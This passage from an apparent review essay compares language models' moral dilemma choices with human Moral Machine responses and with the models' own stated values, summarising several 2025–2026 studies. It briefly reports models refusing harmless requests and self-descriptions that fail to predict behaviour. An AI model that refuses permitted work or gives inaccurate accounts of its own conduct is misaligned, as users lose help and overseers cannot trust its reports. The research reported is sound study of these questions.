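Some of these low scores are hard to count as failures. Visitors from Japan favoured larger groups on balance, though their preference was the weakest among the 117 countries ranked. A robot that helped the larger group everywhere would agree with the majority of choices in all four countries, but it would score zero because it treated the countries alike. GPT-4o behaved much like this, giving identical results across countries in 83% of cases about number. A robot that refused to consider status in any country would also score zero.

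More worryingly, GPT-4o's treatment of status changed with the setting. It always put the homeless patient ahead of the executive in 9 of 16 combinations of country and prompt, but in 14 of 16 it always rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's. The order of the options could partly explain this, since the higher-status person was always listed first. Ng and Kasneci calculated that a uniform bias of 5 or 10 percentage points towards the first option would hardly change the overall τ, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect in particular scenarios.

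### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published Moral Machine distances for models released since the January 2026 scaling study. Results from other dilemmas suggest that newer models still differ considerably. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim compared four models from different providers, according to a blog post by the economist Alvin Roth (Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). In trolley-type cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human respondents, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards saving more people.

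The technology news site The Decoder describes a benchmark of ethically charged user requests. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, whereas Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. The benchmark measures obedience to users as well as moral priorities, so its results can't be used to measure how far a model's priorities are from those of Moral Machine visitors.

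In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports that leading models weighed patients' attributes very differently from people and showed little indecision, even where people find the choice hard.

### Stated values and selected actions

These studies all compare a model's choices with people's, but other research compares them with the model's own stated values. This research uses economists' terms. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, calls the principles a model gives in answer to general prompts "stated preferences" and its decisions in concrete scenarios "revealed preferences". Most of these decisions are hypothetical, however, so they are equivalent to dilemma choices.

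In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) made 7,392 combinations of 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values from Schwartz's theory. For each combination, a model first rated how much it agreed with the value, then separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. A language model had written the actions, and people had checked a sample.

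| Model | Agreement score (F1) | Statement and action differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 19.2% |

The researchers describe the gap as substantial, which is surprising if more than 80% of the answers matched. The explanation lies in the score:

F1 = 2 × (both reject the value) / [2 × (both reject the value) + mismatches]

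The score excludes double endorsements, where a model endorsed a value and then acted on it, although they are the most common kind of case. GPT-4o-mini's score implies about 740 double rejections and 1,144 mismatches, which leaves roughly 5,500 double endorsements. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches but got a lower score.

The raw percentages overstate consistency. Because GPT-4o-mini endorsed most values in both tasks, its answers would have matched about 71% of the time even if the tasks had been unrelated. They actually matched 85% of the time, which is clearly better but far from perfect. GPT-3.5 did much worse when it rejected a value. In about nine out of ten such cases, it then chose the action that expressed that value.

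Some mismatches may not be contradictions. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose to delegate tasks, make decisions for a team and enforce deadlines. A manager could do all of these things without valuing dominance over others, but Shen and colleagues count this case as a gap. A language model wrote the actions, and this determined in advance what each value required.

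### The same questionnaire for models and people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The models and the people also chose between responses to real problems posted on Reddit, with each response representing a different value. Each model answered 15,000 of these questions, except Grok-4, which answered 1,500. Each person answered about 107.

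The importance respondents gave each of the ten values in the questionnaire correlated only modestly with how often they chose that value: 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference between them means little. Both are consistent with earlier research on people, which found weak links between general values and behaviour.

The models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But the average person's choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that some responses were better advice whatever the adviser's values. For example, people who don't care much about security may still choose a cautious answer to a question about savings. This would weaken the correlation between choices and questionnaire answers for both models and people.

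The uniformity of the models also limits what researchers can test. With people, they can check whether those who value security most also choose it most often. When ten models make the same choices, there is almost no variation for their stated values to predict.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, looked for behaviour on which models do differ. The study's questionnaire asked 25 models about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09, and it reached 0.40 only for wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which also covered 25 models, found that their self-reports didn't predict concrete behaviour either. These habits aren't moral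 values, but if a model's self-description barely predicts whether it refuses too often, there is little reason to trust its answers about what it would do in a crash.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

Allowing a neutral answer changed people's responses about gender and age, and it changes models' responses too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They ranked the values by these comparisons and again by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

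When models had to pick a side in both the value comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement between the two varied widely. Letting them answer "equal" or "depends" only in the value comparisons raised it considerably. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so only the firmer preferences remained. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices were left.

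Whether a model appears consistent can therefore depend on which answers the researcher allows. Studies of people raise a similar but not identical problem. Bigman and Gray treated "equal" as a substantive view about how cars should behave, whereas Mahajan and colleagues discarded it. A model that answers "depends" in nearly every dilemma may be avoiding the question or responding sensibly to a description that omits too much.

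The researchers also tried putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This often reduced the agreement, and consistently so for Claude models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that even when models reasoned explicitly first, there was still a gap between their stated values and the dialogue they wrote. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning.

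### Reasons given and tasks performed

Models' choices can be predictable even when their explanations are unreliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small model families, including GPT-5-mini, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and the model named the attribute that mattered most. As in a conjoint analysis, the researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from the choices. These weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the model named the attribute they identified as decisive only 61% of the time.

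The second figure couldn't have been much above 80%, because an attribute that supports one option can't explain a prediction that the model would choose the other. But 61% isn't impressive, since only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option in most pairs and a guess would often have been right.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in decisions with uncertain outcomes, where preferences inferred from models' choices described their later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. A model's earlier decisions in similar cases are probably the best starting point for forecasting its later ones, as they are for people.

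Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that many supposedly revealed preferences are still hypothetical. They had 20 models perform the tasks that the models chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions that required ethical judgements, which suggests that Moral Machine tests require answers that models would often decline to give if they could pick another task. Performing a chosen task is the closest this research comes to a choice with real stakes, but it is unclear whether writing a longer answer matters to a model in a way comparable to how losing money or feeling discomfort matters to people.

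Personal stakes raise the same difficulty. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to follow a rule that it could want everyone to follow. Both endorsed cars that save the most lives, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members would be on board. Surveys have found the same conflict in people. The original GPT-4o consistently put others first, which is easy for a model because it has no family or car.

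### What a model may have read

Unlike the Moral Machine's visitors, a language model may have seen the experiment's results before answering. The findings have been public since 2018, and most companies don't disclose their training data. Takemoto considers memorisation an unlikely explanation for the scaling trend, because the program can generate a practically unlimited number of scenes. But a model could get much closer to people's choices without having seen a particular scene, by learning a few published facts, such as that visitors favoured the young and that swerving hardly affected their decisions.

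Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The changes significantly reduced the similarity between people's and models' ratings, by different amounts for different models. This adds to the concern that models have partly learned the familiar versions, although they may just be more sensitive to wording than people are.

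Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Scores rose with model size and correlated at 0.94 with results on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Larger models' answers may therefore come closer to Moral Machine visitors' choices partly because these models encode more information about people.

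Researchers could test this by asking each model what most people would choose in a new scene and what the car should do in that same scene. If a model can predict the visitors' status bias but doesn't have that bias itself, its two answers would differ. The usual distance score can't detect this difference because it uses only one answer per scene and counts any departure from the visitors' average as an error.
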